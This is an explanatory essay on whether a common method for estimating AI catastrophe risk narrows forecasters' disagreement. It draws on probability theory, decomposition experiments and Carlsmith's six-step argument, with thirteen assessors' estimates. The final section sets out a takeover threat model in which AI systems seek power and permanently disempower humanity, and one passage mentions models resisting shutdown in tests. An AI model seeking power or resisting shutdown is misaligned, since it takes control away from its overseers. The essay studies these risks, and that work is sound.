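# Does a Shared Method for Estimating AI Catastrophe Risk Narrow Disagreement or Move It into the Inputs?

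## What a common risk method is, and the two arguments about it

Researchers and forecasters publish estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe. "Catastrophe" can mean anything from a cyberattack that costs billions of dollars to human extinction, and the estimates differ widely even for the most extreme outcomes. One research project had sceptical and worried forecasters debate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics' typical estimate was 0.1%, and the worried group's was 25%. Thirteen people who put numbers on the same six-step argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reached estimates ranging from 0.00002% to more than 75%, a several-million-fold difference.

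Gaps of that size make the estimates hard to act on, since a government that believed 0.1% would presumably want quite different laws from one that believed 25%. One proposed remedy is a common method, an agreed procedure that specifies which event people are estimating, which steps lead to it, how they use evidence and how they combine the numbers. Supporters expect a common method to reduce the spread, which is the distance between different assessors' estimates of the same quantity. Critics expect the disagreement to move into the inputs, which are the values that the procedure requires but does not supply.

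### The parts of a method

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) divides AI risk modeling into scenario building, which traces how a hazard could lead to harm, and risk estimation, which assigns probabilities and amounts of damage to the steps. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Suppose, for example, that two government teams want to estimate how likely criminals are to use AI to black out a large city next year.

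People estimating a risk must first define the event, including whether a two-hour blackout counts, and whether it counts if the attackers used AI only to translate an email. Real definitions differ by much more than this. Under California's SB 53, a law on the developers of the most advanced models, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Someone can give 30% for an event of that size and 0.1% for extinction without contradicting themselves.

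The structure comes next, meaning the steps and links of the model as distinct from the values that go into them. Our two teams might choose three steps: a group attempts an attack, gets into the control systems, and keeps the power off for long enough. They could draw this as an event tree, which starts from the attempt and branches at each success or failure, or as a fault tree, which works back from the blackout through the combinations of failures that would produce it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of both. A third option is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors that feed into it. According to Jackson and colleagues, the field has no consensus on which of these suits which AI risk, and comparing results is a separate problem when groups model the same scenario with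 different structures.

The inputs can come from experiments, historical records or expert elicitation, a structured way to get numerical judgements from specialists when data are lacking. All three have known defects. Benchmarks, the standard tests of what an AI model can do, are good evidence that a capability exists but poor evidence of how often people will use it to do harm. The usual databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part. Few people understand both the attack and the AI, and Jackson and colleagues add that even experts struggle to give informed numbers when they have no data to calibrate on. Nobody yet has a principled way to choose among these sources or combine them.

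A rule of combination turns the inputs into a result. With three steps, the obvious rule is to multiply the inputs. If the teams expect two attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of getting in, and think a group that gets in has a 5% chance of causing the blackout, they should expect 2 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.01 blackouts a year, or roughly a 1% chance of one in a given year. The 5% is a conditional probability, which is the probability of one event assuming another has happened.

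Multiplying the averages of uncertain inputs gives too low an answer when the inputs rise and fall together. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection, so a team that has guessed too low on one step has probably guessed too low on the other. A risk model with five inputs has ten pairs that might move together in this way, and one with ten inputs has forty-five. Most current risk models still treat the inputs as independent, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified.

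Last, a method needs a way to handle uncertainty. The teams can report a single figure, such as 1%, or a range, and they can run a sensitivity analysis, which means varying the inputs to see which ones affect the result most. A range shows how unsure one team is, and is easily confused with the spread, which is how far apart two teams' estimates are. Two teams can each report a narrow range and still be far apart. A model can also leave out part of the risk. If the teams model one way of attacking the grid and criminals have six, their figure is a lower bound on the total risk, however carefully they worked it out.

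States could negotiate most of a common method. They could agree on an event, a date, a diagram, a rule for combining the inputs and a format for reporting uncertainty. They could also agree on how to obtain the inputs, including whom to ask, what evidence those people read beforehand and how to pool their answers. But if they also negotiated the values of the inputs, they would have negotiated the resulting risk estimate, and the method would serve no purpose.

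### What governments have agreed so far

The practical case for a common method is mostly that it allows comparison. In The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of UN University asks how anyone could tell whether AI policy is working without comparing the level of risk from one year to the next. She draws her examples from older UN work. Assessors of food insecurity place countries on a five-level scale, and crossing a set level can trigger intervention, which only makes sense if each level means the same thing everywhere. Epidemic and nuclear monitoring rely more on national bodies that assess themselves and report upwards. This costs the UN less and draws on local knowledge, but countries apply the guidance differently, so the results are hard to combine. Some of the spread in estimates may therefore remain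 even when everyone has agreed to a method, because people carry it out differently.

Another reason for a shared method is diplomatic. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that international progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation required a shared scientific understanding, though that understanding did not guarantee progress.

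The broadest official text on AI risk assessment so far is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). The Network links government bodies that study advanced AI, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union; China is not a member. Its members agreed in November 2024 that a risk assessment should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. They specified, for example, that estimates should be falsifiable and that outsiders should be able to replicate the results. But two teams' assessments could have all six qualities and still use different events, structures and inputs. Each member may also "conduct, apply, and adapt any risk assessments" in line with international and domestic frameworks.

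Since then the Network has changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and concentrated on testing. Its first best practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers how to choose an existing test, run it and keep the scoring comparable between models. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members hope this agreement will make evaluations easier to compare, and they plan to turn to AI agents next. The document standardises some testing but not the estimation of risk. It excludes the interpretation of results, tests of how models tend to behave, and studies of uplift, which is the increase in an attacker's success, reach or harm that comes from using AI. A risk estimate needs all three to get from a test score to a probability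 of harm.

European rules come closer to requiring an estimate. Companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of complying with the EU's AI Act, commit in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* to model each systemic risk and estimate its probability and severity, using methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define the phrase and that specialists do not agree on what it would mean. A company can comply by reporting that a risk is "moderate" or by giving a percentage range and a sum in euros. Signatories have begun to discuss whether to combine companies' forecasts of when models will reach higher levels of capability, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. The combined forecasts would still not estimate the probability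 of a catastrophe.

The United States and China have so far focused on communication. In May 2026 the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). By September they had agreed to continue the talks and were exploring a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). The summit later that month ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The dialogue and the incident channel were still under discussion when Brookings scheduled *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) for late November. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*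 (2026), a wider survey of national rules, finds governments converging on a short list of dangers, on computing thresholds, on testing before release and on incident reporting. None of this is a procedure for estimating a probability, and as of early December 2026 no group of governments appears to have published one.

The United States and China would also have to write any joint procedure together. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging methods for evaluating models, but according to the newsletter aisafetychina, she warned that China would not accept risk-assessment frameworks defined by the United States alone. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes that the two countries begin with how to test for extreme risks, since both countries' tests are new and mostly lack common standards. Researchers still treat the estimation problem as open. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global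 AI Safety Research Priorities* lists risk analysis and loss-of-control risk assessment among its headings for future work.

### Would it help?

Supporters of a common method argue that some disagreement about risk is only misunderstanding. Two forecasters who answer 0.1% and 25% may have different events or dates in mind, or one may assume that governments will step in and the other may not. Readers can't see these differences when each forecaster publishes only a total. If both fill in the same form, they can find and clear up the misunderstandings. They can also find mistakes, such as a step counted twice or a forgotten route to disaster. The remaining disagreement is smaller, and researchers can investigate it. If the two teams in the blackout example differ mainly over how much AI helps a novice break into a network, researchers can give novices an AI model, set them a task and measure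 how much it helps. Jackson and colleagues recommend such trials to check parts of a risk model when nobody can check the whole. They also think that building a risk model is useful before anyone has put a number in it, because the builders have to write down their assumptions.

Nuclear safety is the natural precedent. The Reactor Safety Study had no series of reactor catastrophes to count, so it broke a catastrophe down into smaller failures that engineers had observed, estimated how often each happened, and used those estimates to calculate how likely a catastrophe was.

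Critics reply that this precedent shows the method's limits, because an AI system that escapes human control has no equivalent of the pump with a maintenance record. Each step in the model is conditional on circumstances that nobody has yet seen, so an assessor has to fill it in from a prior, the probability a person gives to something before taking a particular body of evidence into account. Someone who thinks that alarms about new technology usually come to nothing will read a worrying laboratory result as a quirk of the laboratory, while someone who expects capable AI systems to resist correction will read it as confirmation. On this argument, disagreement about an unprecedented event is disagreement about the inputs, and a common form only makes people write it out several times. An assessor who already has a total in mind can even adjust the steps, in good faith, until the product looks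 right.

The same workshop paper offers support for the critics. Jackson and colleagues observe that in the study of catastrophic AI risk, people dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the key inputs. Where data are poor, small changes in assumptions can produce large changes in the result, and extra detail can make the result seem more accurate than it is.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because supporters are mostly thinking of inputs that a trial or an incident record could correct, while critics are mostly thinking of inputs that no available evidence could correct. A common method should therefore work better for AI-assisted cybercrime than for loss of control, since cyberattacks happen all the time. The advantage is still modest, because damage figures vary widely between sources, and as AI becomes a normal part of attacks, it gets harder to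 find out what attackers would have managed without it.

Some people would accept everything the critics say about the spread and still want the common method, because they think moving a dispute from a total into named inputs is progress even if the totals stay exactly as far apart. Two people who know only that their estimates are 25% and 0.1% don't know what to investigate next. If they learn that they differ by a factor of fifty on how likely developers are to notice the problem in time, a funder at least knows which study to pay for. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that when whole models with different assumptions give different answers, the divergence helps identify which assumptions matter most.

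This seems right, but it depends on the disagreement being concentrated in particular inputs. If the worried assessor's estimate is higher than the sceptic's by a similar factor at each of six steps, the six gaps are symptoms of a more general difference that the model leaves out, perhaps in how each person thinks about new technology. Identifying a disputed input is also useful only if a study could change somebody's mind about it.

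### Narrower, better located, more accurate

The claim that a common method "works" can therefore mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

They may mean a narrower range of estimates. This is the simplest meaning to test, by comparing the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest before and after the assessors adopt the method.

They may mean that the method shows more precisely where assessors disagree. One can test this by putting one assessor's value for a single input into the other assessor's model and seeing how much of the gap between their estimates closes. The method has located the dispute if one or two such swaps close most of the gap, but not if every swap closes only a little.

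Or they may mean a more accurate estimate. A narrower range can be a sign of accuracy when people have corrected real mistakes, but a group can also agree and be wrong. If all the teams use the same short list of scenarios, they will all underestimate the total risk. If they all treat linked inputs as independent, they will share that error too. Some researchers have tried replacing human experts with language models because experts are scarce and expensive, but the models could agree closely just because they learned from similar text.

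Politics can have the same effect. If states negotiated a probability of AI catastrophe, all those that signed it would be endorsing the same number. Pouget and colleagues warn that political interests may dilute the findings of a scientific assessment when officials help to draft it, especially when the drafters must assign likelihoods to uncertain futures. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change needs line-by-line approval from 195 governments for its summaries, and critics have accused it of excessive optimism for this reason.

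Weather forecasters combine several models that disagree, weight each by its past skill, and get better-calibrated forecasts than the raw collection of models provides. Jackson and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI, using several models with different structures and no single official one. If they are right, a common method that imposed one structure on everybody could narrow the range of estimates by throwing away useful information.

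Weather forecasters can do this weighting because they find out the next day whether it rained. Actuaries can check a flood risk model against the record of floods. The catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, so nobody can directly measure how accurate the estimates are. The available substitutes are checks on single inputs and the experience of older fields in which several teams assessed the same hazard.

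## What sharing a formula can and cannot change

Some effects of a common method follow from arithmetic and probability theory, so one can work them out before looking at any real case.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose an assessor gets a risk R by multiplying the probabilities of six steps, each conditional on the steps before it. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log R = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p₆

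Base-ten logarithms are convenient here because a difference of one is an order of magnitude. Now let many assessors fill in the same six steps. The variance of their answers is the average squared distance from the mean, and the covariance of two inputs is positive when people who go high on one tend to go high on the other. For the sum above,

Var(log R) = Σ Var(log pᵢ) + 2 Σ Cov(log pᵢ, log pⱼ)

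where the second sum takes each pair of steps once. Six steps have fifteen pairs, so the covariances can easily outweigh the variances.

These covariances measure how estimates vary together across assessors, and they can be large even when the events are unrelated. Someone who is generally pessimistic about technology will tend to give a high number at every step. If one assessor answers 0.8 at each of six steps and another answers 0.4, they differ by a factor of two at each step, but their totals, 26% and 0.4%, differ by a factor of 64.

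The same thing happens in a larger group. Suppose the typical answer on each step is 0.4 and the standard deviation is a factor of two, so an answer one standard deviation higher is 0.8 and one standard deviation lower is 0.2. The table compares an assessor whose total is one standard deviation above the average with one whose total is one standard deviation below. All the figures are invented.

| Correlation between a person's answers on different steps | Variance of log₁₀ R | Standard deviation | Ratio of the high total to the low one |
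|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.73 | about 30 |
| 0.5 | 1.89 | 1.37 | about 560 |
| 1 | 3.24 | 1.80 | about 4,000 |

The correlation can also be negative. If everyone had the same total in mind and only divided it differently among the steps, the average correlation would be −0.2 and the covariances would exactly cancel the variances. People would then agree on the answer even if they disagreed about every input.

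Now suppose the assessors haven't agreed on a structure. Half use one risk model and half use another, and the typical answer from one model is a hundred times the typical answer from the other. This adds 1 to the variance. With a correlation of 0.5, the total variance is 2.89, and the high assessor's total is about 2,500 times the low one's. If they all adopt one of the two models, the variance falls back to 1.89 and the ratio to 560. Agreement on structure can't reduce the spread any further, because the remaining variance comes entirely from the inputs. The spread can even grow if the agreed structure has more steps than people were using before, or steps they find harder to judge.

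Settling a single input would still leave a large disagreement. Suppose an experiment led everyone to give the same value for one of the six steps but did not change their other answers. With a correlation of 0.5, the ratio would fall from about 560 to about 210. It would fall further if the result also made people reconsider the general outlook that raises or lowers their other five answers.

### The same evidence with different priors

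A method can also standardise how people use evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, is simplest when written in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3. The rule is then

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A laboratory result that is ten times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one has a likelihood ratio of 10.

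The sceptic at 0.1% and the worried forecaster at 25% have odds of 1 to 999 and 1 to 3, which differ by a factor of 333. If they accept the same likelihood ratio for a piece of evidence, both multiply their odds by that ratio, so their odds still differ by a factor of 333, however strong the evidence is.

| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Sceptic | Worried forecaster | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of the probabilities |
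|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 (reassuring) | 0.01% | 3.2% | 3 | 322 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.1% | 25% | 25 | 250 |
| 10 | 1% | 77% | 76 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 99.7% | 50 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 91% | 99.97% | 9 | 1.1 |

Whether these two are converging depends on the measure. Evidence for catastrophe with a likelihood ratio of 10 triples the gap between their probabilities in percentage points but cuts the ratio of those probabilities by more than two-thirds. Reassuring evidence narrows the gap and raises the ratio. The gap is widest at a likelihood ratio of about 55, when their probabilities are roughly 5% and 95%, and it doesn't return to its original 25 points until the likelihood ratio reaches about 3,000.

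So a method that standardises the evidence but leaves the priors alone can't remove the original disagreement, and may make it look worse when the evidence is quite strong. It can still prevent a further disagreement about how much the evidence counts. Suppose the worried forecaster gives a result a likelihood ratio of 10, while the sceptic dismisses it with a ratio of 1. The factor between their odds then grows from 333 to 3,330. If they had agreed beforehand how much such a result would count, the factor would have stayed at 333.

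A persistent gap also doesn't prove that anyone is reasoning badly. The political scientist John G. Bullock, writing about partisan voters, points out that people who follow Bayes' rule can learn and still disagree, and that continuing disagreement is never clear evidence of bias.

### When opinions must merge

Some theorems show that, under certain conditions, people with different priors must end up agreeing. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best known one in 1962. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains that it applies to two people who watch the same stream of data indefinitely and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Their beliefs must also be "absolutely continuous" with respect to each other, which means that neither assigns zero probability to anything the other thinks possible. Both people are then certain that their forecasts of the whole future of the stream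 will become practically identical.

A coin example shows how this fits with the constant ratio of odds. Suppose a coin is either fair or biased to land heads 75% of the time. The sceptic gives a 0.1% probability that it is biased, and the worried forecaster gives 25%. Each head multiplies the odds of bias by 1.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.5. If 100 tosses produce 75 heads, the odds are multiplied by about 480,000 in total, which puts the sceptic at 99.8% and the worried forecaster above 99.999%. Their odds still differ by a factor of 333, but they now make nearly the same prediction for the next toss. A third person who started at exactly zero would still be at zero, because zero times 480,000 is zero.

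Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's figure, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on indefinitely. The theorem holds because each person's estimate is evidence for the other. Suppose both start at 1%, and one has private evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 while the other has independent evidence with a ratio of 5. Separately they reach 9% and 5%. Once they exchange figures, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was and multiply the two ratios, and both arrive at 34%.

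The result in that example depends on the shared 1% prior. The sceptic and the worried forecaster have different priors. If each knows the other's prior, they can pool their evidence just as well by exchanging figures, but their odds will still differ by a factor of 333. Aumann's theorem therefore guarantees agreement only when its assumptions hold. If honest people talk for long enough and still disagree, at least one of those assumptions is false, and the common prior is an obvious candidate.

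Economists often defend the assumption of a common prior by arguing that long shared experience would produce one. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) found a weakness in this argument in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*. They very slightly relaxed the usual assumption that people know what the evidence would look like if a claim were true and if it were false.

In its main example, two people want to know whether the world is in state A or state B, and they see an endless public series of signals, each either a or b. Both are almost sure they know roughly how informative the signals are, but they allow a small chance that the signals mean nothing. To illustrate with invented numbers, one person expects 70% of the signals to be a's in state A and the other expects 72%, each give or take half a percentage point. Both give a 1% chance that the signals are uninformative.

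If the long-run share of a's is 70%, as the first person expected, the likelihood ratio is nearly 10,000 in favour of A. The second person expected 72%. Chance can't explain a two-point gap in an endless series, so this person concludes that the signals are meaningless and returns to the prior. If the share is 72%, the reverse happens. If it is 60%, both discard the signals. With priors for A of one third and two thirds, their beliefs remain at least a third apart in every case. Before seeing any signals, each is nearly certain that they will learn the truth and that the other won't.

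Throwing away an endless supply of evidence over two percentage points is a deliberately extreme example, but people do become suspicious of evidence that doesn't fit. Acemoglu and colleagues mention inspectors looking for a covert nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue at every site in the country would suggest that the instruments were faulty.

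Whether agreement breaks down in this way depends on how quickly people's probabilities fall off for frequencies further from the one they expect. Agreement survives a little uncertainty if the probabilities fall off exponentially, as in the normal distribution, but it may not if they fall off more slowly, as in the Pareto distribution. Even when agreement eventually breaks down, the two people's beliefs can stay close for a long time first.

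This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins. The two people in the example come to agree about how often they will see an a, but they still disagree about what the a's mean. Similarly, two AI risk assessors could make identical forecasts of how often models will resist shutdown in laboratory tests and still disagree about whether such tests have any bearing on a catastrophe.

A one-off catastrophe doesn't meet most of the conditions for merging. Nobody can observe a long series of AI catastrophes, and after an extinction nobody would be left to revise an estimate. People can observe a series of related events, such as test results and security incidents. If assessors all follow the same incident reports, their forecasts of next year's incidents should become more alike. But their estimates of catastrophe risk also depend on how incidents lead to catastrophe, which incident reports alone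 may never reveal. Assessors also disagree on how to read the evidence and don't start from a common prior.

The ban on zero probabilities is easier to follow, since an assessor can avoid answering 0%. But an assessor can still break it without noticing, because leaving any route to disaster out of a risk model in effect gives that route a probability of zero.

Even where the conditions hold, the theorem doesn't guarantee agreement by any particular date. If the evidence about AI arrived as independent findings, each pointing towards danger with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, the sceptic and the worried forecaster would need 84 of them just to get back to 25 percentage points apart.

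### Experiments on splitting a judgement

Supporters of a common method also expect people to judge the parts of a problem better than the whole. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s in studies of decomposition, usually with quantities the experimenters could look up.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, recruited 280 people through the University of Oregon's daily newspaper and gave them ten problems, such as estimating the number of car accidents in the United States each year. They randomly assigned people either to estimate the answer directly or to estimate several components, which the experimenters then multiplied. Everyone who estimated components for a given problem used the same ones, so the experiment is a small test of a shared method in which people supply their own inputs.

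In the table, the error is the factor by which people typically missed the true value, so 1 would be perfect. The spread is the upper quartile of the estimates divided by the lower quartile, converted from the paper's logarithms.

| Problem | Error, direct | Error, split | Spread, direct | Spread, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
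| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 | 10 | 140 |
| Bank failures | 10 | 20 | 42 | 55 |
| Area of the US | 34 | 1.7 | 200 | 2.3 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 | 23 | 71 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20 | 16 | 100 | 12 |
| Car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 | 15 | 52 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17 | 10 | 100 | 29 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 46 | 6.9 | 2,000 | 7.8 |

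Splitting narrowed the spread on five problems and widened it on five. It did better on the six problems with answers in the millions or billions, narrowing the spread on four of them and reducing the error on five, though only three of those five error reductions were statistically significant. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the median gain on these six problems as roughly twentyfold, but they get that figure by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them gives a median improvement of about fourfold. On the four problems with small answers, splitting usually made the estimates worse.

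In the most instructive case, car accidents, the direct estimates agreed fairly closely, with the middle half running from 100,000 to 1.5 million, but the true number was 24 million. When people split the problem, the middle half ran from about 1.2 million to 63 million, so they agreed less but their range included the right answer. (The printed error of 1.9 is hard to reconcile with such a wide range, so the ranges are probably the better guide here.) Someone comparing only the spreads would have concluded that the method failed.

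MacGregor and Armstrong explain the mixed results by arguing that splitting an estimate into parts helps under three conditions. The whole must be hard to estimate, the parts must be easier, and people's errors on the parts must not go in the same direction. Two overestimates of 20% multiply to an overestimate of 44%, and six make the answer about three times too high. The wheat problem met all three conditions. The immigration problem didn't, because people disagreed as much about each part as about the total. One part was the population of the United States, which the experimenters had assumed everyone knew, but the median answer was wrong by a factor of almost two.

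Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) avoided that problem in *Divide and Conquer?* by giving the population figure to participants, who reported that the parts were easier to estimate than the whole. A shared method for AI risk could likewise supply any inputs that are already known.

Decomposition has a better record at making each person's own estimates consistent. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, derived a formula for the random error in a probability assembled from parts, and used it to work out when splitting would help. In Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions both directly and indirectly, through a related event, and repeated the questionnaire so experimenters could measure consistency.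 The indirect answers were more consistent and more accurate.

That kind of splitting differs from a chain of steps in that it averages estimates, which cancels some of the random error, and this matters for risk models. For example, to judge the chance of a recession, one can estimate it with and without an oil shock, then average the two estimates, weighting each by the chance that it applies. If the two estimates are 60% and 20%, a shock is as likely as not, and each of the three inputs has an independent random error of 10 percentage points, the error in the result is only about 8 points. Multiplying six steps does not cancel error in this way, because the variances of their logarithms add up. People who are more consistent with themselves will also not necessarily be closer to each other, because a sceptic can be perfectly consistent at 0.1%.

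There is very little evidence on the decomposition used in AI risk models, which multiplies conditional probabilities for an event that either happens or doesn't. The forum post *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found surprisingly little research on whether decomposition improves forecasts, and adds that most of the methods in that review look quite unlike multiplied probabilities. It also cites critics who think that multiplying many steps biases estimates downward. A commenter adds that people who have to split a question probably think about it for longer, which might explain some of the gains.

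### What people miss when a branch is missing

A shared structure can also mislead everyone in the same way. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with a fault tree of the reasons a car might fail to start. This account follows Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*.

The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief, plus one for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each. The 93 students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "other". Another 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Those causes now belonged under "other", so its share should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14.0%. A third group of 26 saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches and put 22.7%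 under "other", when it should have been 61.1%. Everyone had been told in the instructions that the main categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience made the same mistake. The 16 who saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches put 21.5% under "other", but the answers of 13 mechanics who saw the full tree implied it should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the experts almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing branches' share into "other" and students with the same tree moved about 16%, though the groups of mechanics were small. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

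Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested three explanations for this problem: that people can't easily think of the missing causes, that the categories are ambiguous, and that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. If trust plays a part, an official diagram endorsed by dozens of governments could make the problem worse.

An "other" box is therefore a weak safeguard against an incomplete model, and the missing branches may also lower people's estimates of the total risk. In a follow-up experiment, people who saw a pruned tree judged starting failures from all causes less likely than people who saw the full tree did. An AI risk model that left out half of the routes to disaster could similarly lower the estimates of everyone who filled it in, and those estimates might agree fairly closely.

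A diagram can omit links between failures as well as whole branches. Slovic and colleagues describe a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five of a reactor's emergency core cooling systems because the designers had not kept the systems' electrical cables apart. If each system had a 1% chance of failing and the five were independent, the chance of all five failing would be one in ten billion. Teams using the same diagram could all have agreed on that figure, and comparing their answers would not have revealed the problem with the cables.

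## Carlsmith's six-step estimate, filled in by thirteen people

The experiments on splitting a judgement mostly used quantities that somebody could look up. The nearest equivalent for AI catastrophe began with a report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which split the argument that AI systems might permanently take control away from humanity into six steps and put a probability on each. Carlsmith's employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, then had twelve reviewers and later a panel of forecasters fill in the same six steps. Because they all estimated the same event, by the same date, with the same structure, the exercise comes close to a test of a shared method, though nobody designed it as one. The estimates date from 2021 to 2023, and some of the people who made them may have changed their minds since.

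### The six steps

The argument concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and understand the world well enough to see how gaining power over people would help those plans. Carlsmith's percentage for each step below assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and all of the steps have to happen by 2070.

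1. **Timelines:** it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. **Incentives:** there are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. **Alignment difficulty:** it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to use (40%).
4. **High-impact failures:** some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways and cause great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total (65%).
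5. **Disempowerment:** this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. **Catastrophe:** that loss of power is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The rule of combination is multiplication:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%

Most of Carlsmith's doubt is about the middle steps. On alignment difficulty, he expected full control over a system's goals to be very hard, but he thought ordinary testing would expose many dangerous systems before anyone used them. On disempowerment, he pointed out that $1 trillion in damage is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas and falls far short of ending human control.

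Carlsmith was unsure of his numbers. Low and high values for the steps gave results from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also called the result a lower bound, since AI systems could take over without all six premises being true. For instance, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

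### Twelve more sets of numbers

Open Philanthropy picked some of the reviewers because it expected them to disagree with the report, in one direction or the other, so their estimates probably vary more than those of a random group of specialists would have. But they had all read Carlsmith's figures before giving their own, which may have brought their estimates closer together. And because the questionnaire came after the report, there is no record of what they would have said without the six steps. The exercise therefore shows how much the reviewers disagreed when they all used the method, but not whether the method narrowed their disagreement.

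The table gives all the answers in per cent, ordered by each person's own total. The second-to-last column is the product of the six answers, which a few people did not use as their total.

| Assessor | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Own total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
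| Second anonymous reviewer | over 99 | 50 | none | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | – | below 0.001 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none | 1.7 | 2 |
| First anonymous reviewer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
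| Joe Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5.1 | 5 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 | 9 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11 | 12 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | 65 |
| Nate Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | 69 | over 77 |

Wallace's product covers the five steps he answered. Soares based his total on a three-step version and worked out the six-step figures only as a check.

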